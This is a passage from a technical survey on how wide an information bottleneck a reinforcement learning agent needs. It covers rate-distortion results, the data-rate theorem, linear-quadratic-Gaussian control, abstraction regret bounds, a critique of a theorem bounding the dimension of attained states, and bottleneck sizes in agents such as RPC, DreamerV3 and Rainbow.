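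A version with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) holds for the value from the start state, but in this example it permits a loss larger than the maximum value. The bottleneck objective can still be useful for finding abstractions. In tests on an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms, the algorithm merged all states into one when the objective gave compression the most weight, and kept more states as the weight on performance increased. But the theorem gives only a weak guarantee on the number of states when tasks are long. The method also requires a known expert policy and the distribution of states the expert visits.

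Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use rate-distortion theory for an agent without an expert. They measure a different quantity, the information the agent must acquire about an unknown environment over the whole of learning. Suppose 1,024 buttons are arranged in 32 rows of 32. One button gives a reward of 1 per press, the others in its row give 0.9, and the rest give 0. If every button is equally likely to be the best, finding it takes 10 bits. Finding its row takes 5 bits, and pressing any button in that row then loses at most 0.1 per press.

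In general, a near-optimal action never requires more information than the optimal one:

H(A\*) ≥ I(A\*;E) = R(0) ≥ R(D)

Here A\* is the optimal action and E the environment. The agent picks its own target action Ã by minimising

E[(r(A\*) − r(Ã))²] + β I(E;Ã)

where r is the mean reward of an action. It uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. It computes how often each action is the target, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. It then updates the probability of each action in each environment, making it proportional to that frequency times exp(−loss/β), where the loss is the squared shortfall in reward. The agent repeats this as its beliefs change. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) relates the weight to the slope of the rate-distortion curve. With β on the information term, β is the amount of loss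 that one more nat would remove at the chosen point.

The method needs a prior distribution over environments, and the 2021 analysis assumes that actions have no delayed consequences. The 5 bits in the example are also unrelated to the rate of a bottleneck on the observation, because an agent that had learned the right row could press the same button forever without reading any input.

### The bits needed to control a linear system

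Control theory has a limit on the bits per step that does account for delayed consequences. Suppose a system's state is a list of numbers, and without control each number is multiplied by a fixed factor, its eigenvalue, at every step. A number with an eigenvalue above 1 in size grows without limit unless the controller corrects it. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can keep the state bounded only if it receives, on average, at least

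Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step

where the sum is over the eigenvalues λᵢ that are larger than 1 in size. If random disturbances also affect the system, the rate has to be strictly higher.

With eigenvalues of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the minimum is log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1.58 bits per step, because uncertainty grows along with the state. If the controller knows the first two components of the state only to within a small rectangle, the rectangle's area triples at each step. One bit can at best halve the area, so the controller needs log₂ 3 bits per step to keep it from growing. The third component shrinks by itself and needs no bits.

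This limit holds for any encoder and controller, including neural networks, but it can be very low. In the standard version of CartPole, the lean of a nearly upright pole grows by about 8 per cent per step if nothing pushes the cart. For small angles the system is approximately linear, so balancing the pole takes about 0.11 bits per step. The theorem does not limit the width.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, which assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian disturbances, adds a measure of performance, a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. Takashi Tanaka and co-authors showed how to minimise the information that flows from the state to the control while keeping the cost below a set level. In their solution, a sensor takes noisy linear measurements of the state, a Kalman filter estimates the state from these and earlier measurements, and a linear controller acts on the estimate.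 The solution also determines how many measurements the sensor takes per step, which is the width of this bottleneck.

The calculation is simple when the numbers in the state are independent. Let a be the eigenvalue of one of them, w the variance of its random disturbance, and p the variance of the error that remains after a measurement. By the next step, the variance of the error has grown to a²p + w, and the new measurement has to bring it back to p. This takes

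½ log₂[(a²p + w)/p] = ½ log₂(a² + w/p) bits

If the task tolerates a very large error, w/p approaches zero and the required number of bits approaches log₂ a, as in the data-rate theorem. But for a number with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and w = 1, the error variance never exceeds 1.33 even without measurement, so the sensor should measure it only if the task requires more precision than that. The table shows the solution that uses the fewest bits for the three eigenvalues above, with w = 1 and equal weight on each error.

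| Total error variance allowed | Measurements per step | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 3.39 |
| 2.58 | 2 | 2.21 |
| 5.0 | 2 | 1.83 |
| Any finite amount | 2 | Just above 1.58 |

The third measurement becomes worthwhile when the allowed error falls below about 2.58. As in the Gaussian information bottleneck, the trade-off between information and performance determines the width.

The sensor that uses the fewest bits for a given error has width two. A single measurement of the sum of the three numbers would also keep the errors bounded, because the numbers change at different speeds and the filter can separate them over several steps.

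The bits in this table also differ from those that most reinforcement learning methods penalise. The Kalman filter keeps its last estimate, so only new information counts towards the total. A policy without memory must pass everything it needs through Z again at each step, and the penalty counts all of it.

### How much data the agent has

With limited experience, a coarse abstraction can be better than an accurate one, because the agent has fewer abstract states to learn about. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse this trade-off for agents that explore while acting through a given abstraction. They measure regret, the total return an agent loses compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. For an optimistic algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried actions, and enough data, regret over K episodes of H steps is at most of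 the order

ε_rep K + H√(XAT)

up to logarithmic factors. X is the number of abstract states, A the number of actions, and T = HK the total number of steps. The quantity ε_rep limits how much value the agent can lose per episode because merged states are not exactly alike.

The loss from merging grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the loss from learning grows with the square root of that number. Suppose episodes have 5 steps and there are 2 actions. One abstraction has 20 states and an ε_rep of 0, and another has 5 states and an ε_rep of 0.01. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 5-state abstraction has the smaller bound on total loss for up to about 12.5 million episodes, and the 20-state abstraction does after that. The best number of abstract states therefore depends on how long the agent will train. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas,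 2026) splits the loss in a similar way to refine an abstraction during training.

The bound depends on X instead of the number of original states S only because the agent receives the abstraction in advance. If the agent has to choose among all possible abstractions, Kandemir and Çelikok show that its worst-case regret grows with √S, so abstraction gives no advantage. Some ways of choosing also favour abstractions that are too small. An agent that scores abstractions by how well they predict their own next abstract state may keep one that merges states with different best actions, because its data contain no evidence against the merger. The agent's regret then grows linearly with the number of episodes.

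Using few abstract states may also help an agent handle larger tasks than it trained on. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the loss when training and test episodes start in different places. The bound is the sum of the error from merging states and the error from differences between the training and test tasks. Errors are weighted by how often the agent visits each state, so a rarely visited state can fit its group badly with little effect. For example, if an agent walks down a long corridor to a reward, every position except the last can be one abstract state. The rule based on action values could not merge these positions without a large tolerance, because their values depend on the distance to the reward.

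Mustakim and Lehnert tested an agent on a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent doesn't see its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or farther away. The abstract state is the last k actions and observations, so with four actions and two observations there are at most 8ᵏ abstract states. They built a table of the best actions for starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested it from 50 steps away. The agent made the fewest mistakes with a history of four steps, which allows at most 4,096 abstract states. Shorter histories contained too little information about the direction of the goal. Longer ones often produced sequences that were missing from the table, and the agent then moved at random.

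The second kind of failure may be less severe in a neural network, which can give a sensible answer for a sequence that resembles those in its training data. Mustakim and Lehnert also computed the table by listing all possible histories, and they leave the design of a learning algorithm for future work.

They derive a formula for the effect of size on the loss. With n abstract states, T training steps and A actions, its main terms are

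1/nᴬ + n/T

As n increases, the loss from merging falls and the loss from abstract states that the agent has not visited rises, so there is a best size in between. The formula is only accurate up to unknown constants, and it assumes that every distribution of visits over abstract states is equally likely. The exponent also looks doubtful, because dividing the range of action values into a grid, as above, gives an error that falls as 1/n^(1/A), much more slowly than in the printed formula. With A = 4, T = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, the printed formula is lowest at about 8 abstract states, while the version with the slower rate is lowest at about 520. The U-shape is plausible, but the formula can't be used to choose a size.

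*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Clauw et al., 2025) proposes a measure of transferability that does not depend on the encoder, so it cannot be used to choose between bottleneck sizes.

### Which size each result bounds

| Result | Size | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by best action | Number of abstract states | The optimal policy |
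| Merging by similar action values | Number of abstract states | The optimal action values |
| Compression of an expert's states | Number of abstract states, through their entropy | The expert's policy and the states it visits |
| Labels for a single decision | Number of codes | The loss of every response in every situation |
| Choosing what to learn | Bits about the environment, over all of learning | A prior over environments |
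| Data-rate theorem | New bits per step | The linear dynamics |
| Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control | New bits and measurements per step | The linear dynamics, the noise and the cost |

Like the earlier limits on the number of codes, the results that count abstract states do not determine the bottleneck's width. They also describe the best possible encoder for that number of codes, but training may find a worse one, as the grouping of situations in Li and Shen's experiment illustrates.

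Merging states by best action or by action value also requires solving the task first, and an agent that already had the optimal action values could pick the action with the highest value.

Only the linear-quadratic-Gaussian result gives a number of coordinates, and it requires a linear system with known dynamics. Neither condition holds for an agent that learns from camera images, because the images are a nonlinear function of the state and the agent has to learn the dynamics while it trains.

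## A bound on dimension from the geometry of the states an agent attains

Tiwari and colleagues pointed out that bottleneck methods give no limit on width, and derived a limit on dimension that depends only on the number of action coordinates, d_a. A designer knows d_a before training, even when the dynamics are unknown. They reason that an agent with few controls can visit only a low-dimensional part of its state space. For the simulated cheetah, which has 18 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates, their theorem implies that the states reachable from a given starting point within a short time lie near a surface of at most 13 dimensions.

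### Manifolds and intrinsic dimension

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Its dimension, or intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small patch. The example in the 2025 paper is the side of a cylinder, the points (x, y, z) with x² + y² = 1 and z between −h and h. Each point has three coordinates, but an angle and a height determine all three, so the side is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space.

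The angle and the height describe any patch of the cylinder well, but not the whole cylinder, because the angle has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0 somewhere, and neighbouring points on either side of the jump get very different codes. Flattening the cylinder into a ring, with the height as the distance from the centre, removes the jump, so two smooth coordinates cover the whole surface. The paper presents the cylinder as a surface that no single set of two coordinates can cover, but the ring gives such a set. The surface of a ball also has dimension 2, but it can't be flattened in this way and needs three coordinates. A bottleneck uses one code for all states, so it can need more coordinates than the dimension of the manifold.

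Many researchers assume that high-dimensional data such as photographs lie near a manifold of much lower dimension. Others had assumed the same about the states of a reinforcement learning agent, and Tiwari and colleagues set out to prove it.

### One input can reach every state

*On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2022), a preprint from the same group, gave an earlier version of the result. It claimed that, under certain conditions, all reachable states form a manifold of dimension at most d_a + 1 as a consequence of the environment's transitions alone. An agent that picks one action and holds it for some time does produce a set of that dimension, since d_a numbers give the action and one more gives the time.

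An agent that changes its action can do better. Take an object on a line whose state consists of its position, velocity and acceleration, and whose single action u sets how fast the acceleration changes. Control theorists call this a chain of integrators, because each number is the accumulated total of the next. If the object starts at rest at zero and the agent holds u for a time t, the state is

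position ut³/6, velocity ut²/2, acceleration ut

These states form a two-dimensional surface on which 2 × velocity² = 3 × position × acceleration. If the agent applies u = 1 for one second and u = −1 for the next, the object ends up with position 1, velocity 1 and acceleration 0, which is off the surface. With three consecutive values of u, the agent can reach any combination of position, velocity and acceleration. For a chain of n integrators it needs n values of u, so the reachable states have dimension n, although d_a + 1 is always 2.

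In this example the agent follows a fixed schedule of actions (open-loop control). A policy instead chooses its action from the current state, but that restriction alone doesn't make the claim true. If a path through the state space never crosses itself, some smooth policy takes the same action as the schedule at each point on the path. Paths in three or more dimensions seldom cross themselves, so smooth policies can reach nearly every state the schedules can.

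The group withdrew the preprint on 10 August 2024 because of an issue with one of the proofs.

### The 2025 theorem

The replacement, which Tiwari and colleagues presented as an oral paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, concerns attained states: those that an agent gets to with the policies its training produces. It relies on the following assumptions:

- Transitions are deterministic, time is continuous, and the agent starts from a fixed state s.
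- The dynamics are control-affine, which means that the state moves at the rate g(s) + Σ hⱼ(s)aⱼ. Here g is the drift, or how the state changes without any action, and hⱼ is the direction in which the j-th action coordinate pushes it. All these functions are smooth.
- The policy is a network with one hidden layer whose width goes to infinity while the learning rate goes to zero. Training changes only the first layer of weights.
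- The network is linearised. Its output is the output at the random initial weights plus a term proportional to the change in the weights. It remains a nonlinear function of the state, but its features never change.
- An oracle supplies the gradient of the action value, and the noise in the updates is bounded.

The theorem concerns many agents with different random initial weights, all trained for the same time. Each one starts from s and acts for a time shorter than δ. The state it reaches is the sum of two parts. The first concentrates around a manifold of dimension at most 2d_a + 1, meaning that the probability of lying farther than a distance D from the manifold falls exponentially as D grows. The second is an error of order δ³. The rate of the exponential decay depends on the drift, on how quickly the effect of the actions changes from state to state, and on the training time. The theorem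 gives no value for the rate, so a designer can't calculate how close to the manifold the states will be.

### Where 2d_a + 1 comes from

The proof expands the state after a short time t as a series in t and stops after the t² term:

s(t) = s + t × (rate of change) + (t²/2) × (change in that rate) + error of order t³

Tiwari and colleagues then sort the terms by direction. The drift traces out a curve, which adds one dimension. The directions h₁, h₂ and so on add d_a. Another d_a directions describe how the effect of each action coordinate changes as the state moves. The remaining terms involve products of random actions. The proof replaces these products with their averages, which is why it shows that the states concentrate around the manifold rather than lie exactly on it.

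The paper is inconsistent about the total dimension. The proof sketch has 2d_a + 1 directions at a fixed time, and so 2d_a + 2 dimensions when time varies, but the theorem also allows time to vary and has only 2d_a + 1. Tiwari and colleagues also conjecture 2d_a + 3 dimensions for the states that an agent attains over the whole of training, because training time adds a degree of freedom. For the cheetah, the three figures are 13, 14 and 15.

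When the appendix regroups the t² terms, it also omits the one in which the action pushes the state to a place where the drift is different. In the chain of integrators, this term turns a change in acceleration into a change in velocity. The omission probably explains why the paper gives a lower limit of d_a + 1 = 2 for linear systems. In a chain of three integrators that starts with nonzero velocity, the position depends on the time, the velocity also depends on the first action, and the acceleration also depends on how fast the action changes. These three coordinates can vary independently, so the limit should be 3.

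The theorem's figure of 2d_a + 1 survives the omission, because a simpler count gives the same number. Up to an error of order t³, the final state depends only on the time, the action at the start, and the rate at which the action is changing at the start. That is 1 + d_a + d_a numbers. The same count works when the series stops earlier or later:

| Error | What determines the state | Limit on dimension | Cheetah, 6 actions | Dog, 38 actions |
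|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order t² | Time and action | d_a + 1 | 7 | 39 |
| Order t³ | Also the action's rate of change | 2d_a + 1 | 13 | 77 |
| Order t⁴ | Also the change in that rate | 3d_a + 1 | 19 | 115 |

(The agent for the dog, the largest robot in the DeepMind Control Suite, observes 223 numbers.) The first row has the same limit as the withdrawn preprint, and the second has the same limit as the 2025 theorem. With one more term in the series, the cheetah's limit is 19, which is no restriction because its state has only 18 numbers.

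This count holds for any smooth policy with bounded derivatives, and even for a smooth schedule of actions, so it doesn't depend on the wide network or the training. The chain of integrators therefore satisfies the theorem's bound even though one input can drive it to any state. Setting u = 1 moves the object by 0.00017 in a tenth of a second, which is part of the error, but by 20.8 in five seconds. The theorem limits dimension over short times only, and the limit rises with the accuracy required and the time over which the agent is followed.

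The network model might restrict the states further over long times, but the proof doesn't show this, and random initial weights probably let the action and its successive rates of change vary separately. Training could narrow the set of states if agents with different initial weights converged on similar behaviour, but the theorem doesn't rely on that either.

### Estimating dimension from data

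The experiments cover longer times than the theorem does, so they could in principle support a stronger claim. Tiwari and colleagues first checked the network model on the cheetah. They trained ordinary and linearised networks with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and averaged over 16 seeds. The difference in return shrank as the networks grew wider, and the returns matched during training at widths above 2¹⁵, or 32,768 hidden units. But the DDPG agents in their next experiment had a single hidden layer of only 400 units.

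To measure the dimension of the attained states, they used an estimator that Elena Facco and co-authors published in 2017. For each data point, the program finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions around there, then

P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

On a line, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a plane a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line through the origin with slope d, so the program estimates d by fitting that line. Because the method uses only two neighbours, it tolerates changes in density from place to place and some curvature.

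A dimension estimate based on distances between neighbouring points misses any direction in which the data vary less than the typical distance between neighbours. For example, 100 points on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide look like a line. The estimate also depends on units, since the distances combine angles with speeds. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the estimate no longer describes a small patch and usually comes out too low. With 10,000 points spread over 13 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically about half the width of the data away.

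Tiwari and colleagues recorded states from trained agents on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They pooled evaluation runs from several seeds and estimated the dimension from ten random subsamples. In all four tasks the estimate was far below the size of the state and also below 2d_a + 1.

The low estimates are consistent with the bound but support it only weakly. A robot that has learned to run repeats the same stride, and the states of a perfectly regular stride form a closed loop, which has dimension 1 regardless of the number of actions. The estimates would therefore be low even if the theorem were false. The data also come from entire episodes, while the theorem covers a short time after one fixed state.

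The chain of integrators is a better test, because control theory shows that one input can drive it to any state. Tiwari and colleagues used chains with 3 to 10 state variables. For each length, they drew 1,000 random linearised policies with 1,024 hidden units, ran each for 5 seconds in steps of 0.01, and estimated the dimension of the 500,000 states. The estimate never exceeded 3, which is the bound 2d_a + 1 for one input.

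The estimator's weaknesses matter a great deal here because the data consist of 1,000 curves with 500 closely spaced points on each. If the curves spread evenly over nine directions, the typical gap between neighbouring curves is nearly half the width of the whole set, while the gap between neighbouring points on a curve averages about 0.2 per cent of its length. A state's two nearest neighbours are then almost always on its own curve, so the estimate reflects individual trajectories rather than the range of states that different policies reach. Recording only the final state of each of many thousands of policies would avoid this problem.

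### Agents with a narrow layer and with a sparse one

The withdrawn preprint also contained the most direct test of width. The group gave a DDPG agent a narrow hidden layer that learned a low-dimensional representation together with the policy, and reported that it matched or beat the ordinary agent on four MuJoCo tasks. On the cheetah task, where d_a + 1 is 7, the best width in a sweep was 8.

The error in the proof doesn't invalidate these experiments, but they provide little evidence about which formula is right. Eight is one more than the preprint's limit and well below the 13 of the later theorem. The best width in a sweep may also be larger than the smallest width that works, since a slightly wider layer may be easier to train.

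Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, was a failure, possibly because the target is in a new place in each episode. Both theorems derive their bounds from the dynamics and the number of controls the agent has, but the agent also needs the target's position, which is two more numbers that its actions never change.

The 2025 paper drops the narrow layer. Tiwari and colleagues instead took the SAC algorithm and replaced one layer in its policy and value networks with a layer from CRATE, a framework for networks that compress data lying near several manifolds. The layer computes

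z_new = ReLU(z + αWᵀ(z − Wz) − αλ)

where z is the layer's input, W a square matrix of weights, and α a step size. Subtracting αλ pushes every unit down, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only some of the units are active for a given state. Ideally, states from different manifolds activate unrelated combinations of units, and the codes for states on one manifold span about as many directions as that manifold has dimensions.

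The width of such a layer must be at least the sum of the dimensions of all the manifolds, so Tiwari and colleagues used 1,024 units for both their agent and the ordinary SAC agent. For the dog, this is enough for 13 separate manifolds of 77 dimensions each.

The tests covered four tasks with many joints: a simulated ant, a four-legged robot that walks, and a dog that stands or walks. Over 16 seeds, the sparse layer improved the return in all four. Ordinary SAC failed to learn either dog task, while the sparse version did far better. The sparse version was slower, running at 65 steps per second instead of 90 on the ant and 61 instead of 81 on the standing dog. Changing α for the value network made little difference on the ant. On humanoid tasks, the results varied widely between and within settings, but the sparse version stayed ahead of ordinary SAC.

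The large gains on the dog tasks suggest that the form of a layer can matter a great deal when the state is large. They are not evidence about width, because both agents had 1,024 units. The experiment also doesn't show that low-dimensional states caused the gains, because a layer that silences most units and adds a correction to its own input could help optimisation for other reasons.

### From the dimension of a manifold to the width of a bottleneck

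Even an exact bound on the dimension of the attained states would not directly give a bottleneck width. A closed loop has dimension 1, but any continuous code that assigns one number to each point of the loop gives at least two points the same number. If a running cheetah's states formed such a loop, two different moments of its stride would have the same code. Two coordinates are enough to give every point of the loop a different code. Whitney's theorem guarantees that 2m coordinates are enough for any smooth manifold of dimension m, and some manifolds need all 2m.

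| | Cheetah | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the action | 6 | 38 |
| Limit on dimension, 2d_a + 1 | 13 | 77 |
| Coordinates that always suffice, 4d_a + 2 | 26 | 154 |
| Numbers the agent receives | 17 | 223 |

The guarantee is useless for the cheetah because the raw input is already narrower. That input omits how far the cheetah has run, so it has one number fewer than the state. For the dog, the guarantee would allow a bottleneck about 30 per cent narrower than the input. Many manifolds need far fewer than 2m coordinates. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showing that a network with two hidden layers can learn to map data on some m-dimensional manifolds to exactly m coordinates without distorting distances.

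These numbers describe a bottleneck that keeps everything about the state. If the theorem held for all the states the agent visits, 4d_a + 2 dimensions would be enough, but a smaller bottleneck could also work. The manifold's dimension may be much lower than the theorem's upper bound, and the agent can usually do without part of the state. A finished policy needs at most d_a coordinates, and the others would be useful only while the agent is still learning.

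The theorem also assumes a fixed starting state, while episodes in MuJoCo tasks begin with small random variations. If the starting state can vary in every direction, the attained states have as many dimensions as the state space. A more useful theorem would bound how far the attained states spread in each direction, since a small spread matters little to a noisy bottleneck.

The bound could still apply to an agent that learns from camera images. If the image is a smooth function of the state, the images of the attained states have no more dimensions than the states do, however many pixels they have. A background video doesn't raise the dimension if it always starts from the same frame, because the frame then depends only on time, which the bound already includes, but a video that starts at a random point does raise it, as does random noise. These random distractors motivate many of the bottleneck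 methods, but the bound's assumption of deterministic transitions excludes them.

### Random transitions

Noise is a problem for the bound even without a video. Over a time t, random disturbances of size σ move the state by about σ√t, which is much more than t² when t is small. With σ = 0.1 and t = 0.02 seconds, the noise moves the state by about 0.014, while the t² term moves it by about 0.0002 if its coefficients are near 1. Noise this large hides the directions that distinguish d_a + 1 from 2d_a + 1. If the disturbances act in every direction, the attained states fill the whole space from the first instant, and one could prove only that they stay close to a manifold.

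Tiwari and colleagues (2025) left random transitions to future work, but expected their analysis to extend to them under suitable assumptions. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) adds both random transitions and exploration noise to the model. Its main theorem describes how one small update of an actor-critic agent changes the distribution of states the agent visits. In the limit of wide networks, the change depends on only five quantities that vary over an episode: the state, the action, the action's sensitivity to the state, the value estimate, and the value estimate's rate of change over time.

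The theorem covers only environments with one number in the state and one in the action, where the attained states can't have more than one dimension anyway. Tiwari and colleagues expect that extending it to more dimensions would take additional effort. They ran the algorithm on simple linear systems with up to 32 numbers in the state, and it learned nearly optimal policies, but they did not test how many dimensions the agent's states occupy in these runs.

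They also acknowledge that linearised networks stay in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the features. But the encoder of an agent with a bottleneck has to learn which features of the input to keep, so a theory of how wide the bottleneck must be would need a network model in which the features change during training.

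## How large bottlenecks are in practice, and ways to set their size

Designers of agents that learn from images usually copy a bottleneck size from an earlier agent, or try several and keep one that works, because no theory gives the size. A few methods set the size partly during training, by dropping features the agent doesn't need or by adding detail as the agent improves.

### Sizes in current agents

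Some agents use discrete codes. Scannell and colleagues represent the state of a simulated robot with 512 latent dimensions, each holding one of 15 codes. Each code is written as two numbers, so the representation is 1,024 numbers wide. DreamerV2 has the same width, with 32 variables of 32 classes each.

VIBES instead uses 50 continuous coordinates with added noise, as does the RPC agent from *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021). RPC keeps each mean between −30 and 30 and the noise's standard deviation at 0.1 or above, so by the formula for a Gaussian channel, each coordinate can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 30²/0.1²), or 8.2 bits. Rainbow, a standard agent for Atari games, passes the image encoder's output to a layer of 512 units without noise.

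| Agent | Width | Values per variable | Most bits per step | How designers chose the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES (2026) | 50 | Continuous, noisy | 191 | Set before training |
| Discrete codebook world model (2025) | 1,024 | 15, in 512 dimensions | 2,000 | Swept |
| RPC (2021) | 50 | Continuous, noisy | 411 | Set before training; other widths made little difference |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | 1,024 | 32, in 32 variables | 160 | Set before training |
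| Rainbow | 512 | Continuous, no noise | No useful limit | Inherited default |

None of these sizes was calculated from the task. The largest finite limit, 2,000 bits, is for an agent that reads short state vectors. The simulated cheetah's observation has 17 numbers, which hold at most 544 bits at 32-bit precision. The limit can't force the agent to discard any of that, so any benefit from the codes probably has another cause.

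*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) shows that DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, can learn more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to Minecraft, with the same settings. Its latent state is again a vector of categorical variables, but the encoder's output is a mixture of 99 per cent the network's own distribution and 1 per cent a uniform one. In a latent state of DreamerV2's size, that mixture would lower the most information it could carry from 160 bits to about 156.

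The penalty probably matters more than this limit. DreamerV3 penalises the difference between the encoder's output and the model's own prediction, so only information that the model failed to predict is penalised. Training ignores the penalty whenever it is below 1 nat (1.44 bits) per step. In earlier world models, designers had to adjust the penalty's weight to the graphics, with a heavy penalty for detailed scenes and a light one for simple games in which single pixels matter. Hafner and colleagues found that the 1-nat allowance and a small weight of 0.1 removed the need for this adjustment. Larger models also scored higher and needed less experience, but they differ in much more than the latent state, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of bottleneck size.

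### Return at a fixed number of bits

RPC lets the designer set the rate directly, as a budget. Training raises β when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers β when the agent stays below it, so the designer doesn't have to find a β that suits the scale of the rewards.

RPC also replaces the fixed prior with a network m, which predicts the next representation z′ from the current one and the action. The reward becomes

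r − β[log p(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a)]

The agent is penalized only for information it could not predict. Suppose the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one coordinate. The penalty is 0.82 nats against a unit Gaussian, but it would be 0.02 nats if m had predicted a mean of 0.9 with the same standard deviation.

The agent can also use fewer bits by seeking out predictable situations. In a simulated driving task, agents allowed fewer bits overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, the agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and a strongly compressed agent stayed farther behind the car ahead.

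Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other bottleneck agents on four simulated control tasks with state vectors and two with images. RPC earned more at the same bit rate on almost all of them, especially at low rates. At 0.3 bits per observation, these were the returns on a two-legged walker:

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| Ordinary bottlenecks | About 530 |

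Ordinary bottlenecks count what the agent already knew again at every step, so the same limit on bits leaves much less room for new information. A rate of 0.3 bits per step is plausible for a walking robot because it counts only new information. The minimum rate for balancing the pole in CartPole is also low, about 0.11 bits per step by the data-rate theorem.

Low rates made some agents more robust. When an adversary slightly changed the state of a simulated ant, agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while agents that used fewer stayed upright. But strongly compressed agents often earn less reward on the task they trained on.

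Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops observing and relies on m's predictions loses at most √(C/2) times the highest possible return, where C is the discounted information over an episode in nats. At 0.3 bits per step and a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 21, so the bound allows a loss of more than three times the highest return. It therefore guarantees nothing at the rates in these experiments.

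On the cheetah, an agent with no information limit used all 50 coordinates. With a limit of 10 bits it used 10 of them, and with 0.3 bits it used 2. These counts don't show that 10 or 2 coordinates would be enough, because a coordinate counts as used only if it differs from the prediction of m. For example, a coordinate that tracks the phase of the cheetah's stride could be fully predictable and so use no bits, but the policy might still need it for every action. The number of used coordinates is an upper limit on the width the policy needs when the prior is fixed, but not when the prediction is learned.

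In a separate experiment, an RPC agent learned to push an object, and a search algorithm then chose values of Z directly to solve new tasks, such as opening a drawer. Eysenbach and colleagues set the width of Z to 3 to make this search easier, rather than basing the width on the amount of information.

### Extra width and extra weights

Several experiments suggest that an agent fails below some width and gains little above it. Todorov and Sabatelli found this with a fixed projection, and the RPC result is consistent with it. The threshold depends on the task. In the withdrawn preprint from Tiwari's group, a width of 8 was best on the cheetah, but Reacher was a failure. The best size also varied for discrete codes. RepDIB usually did best with four groups of codes on Atari and with more groups on simulated robots.

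Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a larger layer can do serious harm, but they use "bottleneck" in a different sense, to mean the weights that connect the image encoder to the first dense layer, in which every unit is connected to every input. If the encoder outputs 32 feature maps of 11 by 11 positions, or 3,872 numbers, a dense layer of 512 units needs about 2 million of these weights. A "low-dimensional bottleneck" in their paper has few weights, and the training objective does not penalise information.

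In one study, researchers trained Rainbow on 20 Atari games with five random seeds. Making every layer four times as large lowered the scores. Enlarging only the first dense layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully enlarged one, lowered them by almost the same amount. Many units in the enlarged dense layer were nearly inactive, and maps of the image areas that most influenced the network's output showed that it attended to irrelevant background.

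Their remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. In the example, the dense layer then reads 32 numbers instead of 3,872 and needs about 16,000 weights. With pooling, agents improved as the dense layer grew to eight times its usual size. Pooling also beat more complicated remedies, such as pruning weights during training and mixtures of experts. It improved results on the full set of 60 Atari games and on Procgen, a set of games with levels generated by a program.

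Pooling reduces both the width of the encoder's output and the number of weights, so its benefit could come from either. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights applied to the encoder's output also helped, even though the output kept its full width. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from the number of trained weights. Todorov and Sabatelli's results fit this explanation, because extra width did harm only when their projection was trainable. Sokar and Castro tested only agents that learn from images, and they do not know whether the result extends to other inputs.

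### Choosing the smallest width by hand

Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, use width as a substitute for the information penalty. Their bottleneck objective, with β on the compression term, is

maximise I(Z′;Z,A) − βI(S′;Z′)

Here S′ is the next observation, Z′ is its representation, and Z and A are the current representation and action. The first term favors a representation that the agent can predict from the previous one. Several training losses address this term, including one for predicting the next representation and one that pushes the representations of different states apart. No loss addresses the second term. Instead, Tao and colleagues use their understanding of the environment's dynamics to pick the smallest width that can still represent them, arguing that the number of coordinates is analogous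 to the number of bits.

| Environment | Width | What the coordinates need to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | 2 | The agent's position |
| Maze with a key | 3 | Position, and whether the agent has the key |
| Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum | 4 | The angle and speed of each joint |

Acrobot's width fits the earlier argument about manifolds. The angle and speed of one joint form a cylinder, which can be flattened into a ring in the plane, so two coordinates are enough for one joint and four for both. The analogy between width and bits is weaker because the encoder adds no noise, so a width of 2 does not limit the rate.

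Tao and colleagues' agent receives an exploration bonus for each state, equal to the state's average distance to its nearest neighbours among the representations of states already visited. In an open maze with 361 cells, the agent reached every cell in about 800 steps. It reached the goal in Acrobot after 576 steps on average, compared with 593 for the next-best method, and in the key maze after 525, compared with 659. With only five trials per method, neither difference is statistically significant. But the next-best method was different in each task, and each of those two methods took far longer than Tao and colleagues' agent on the other task.

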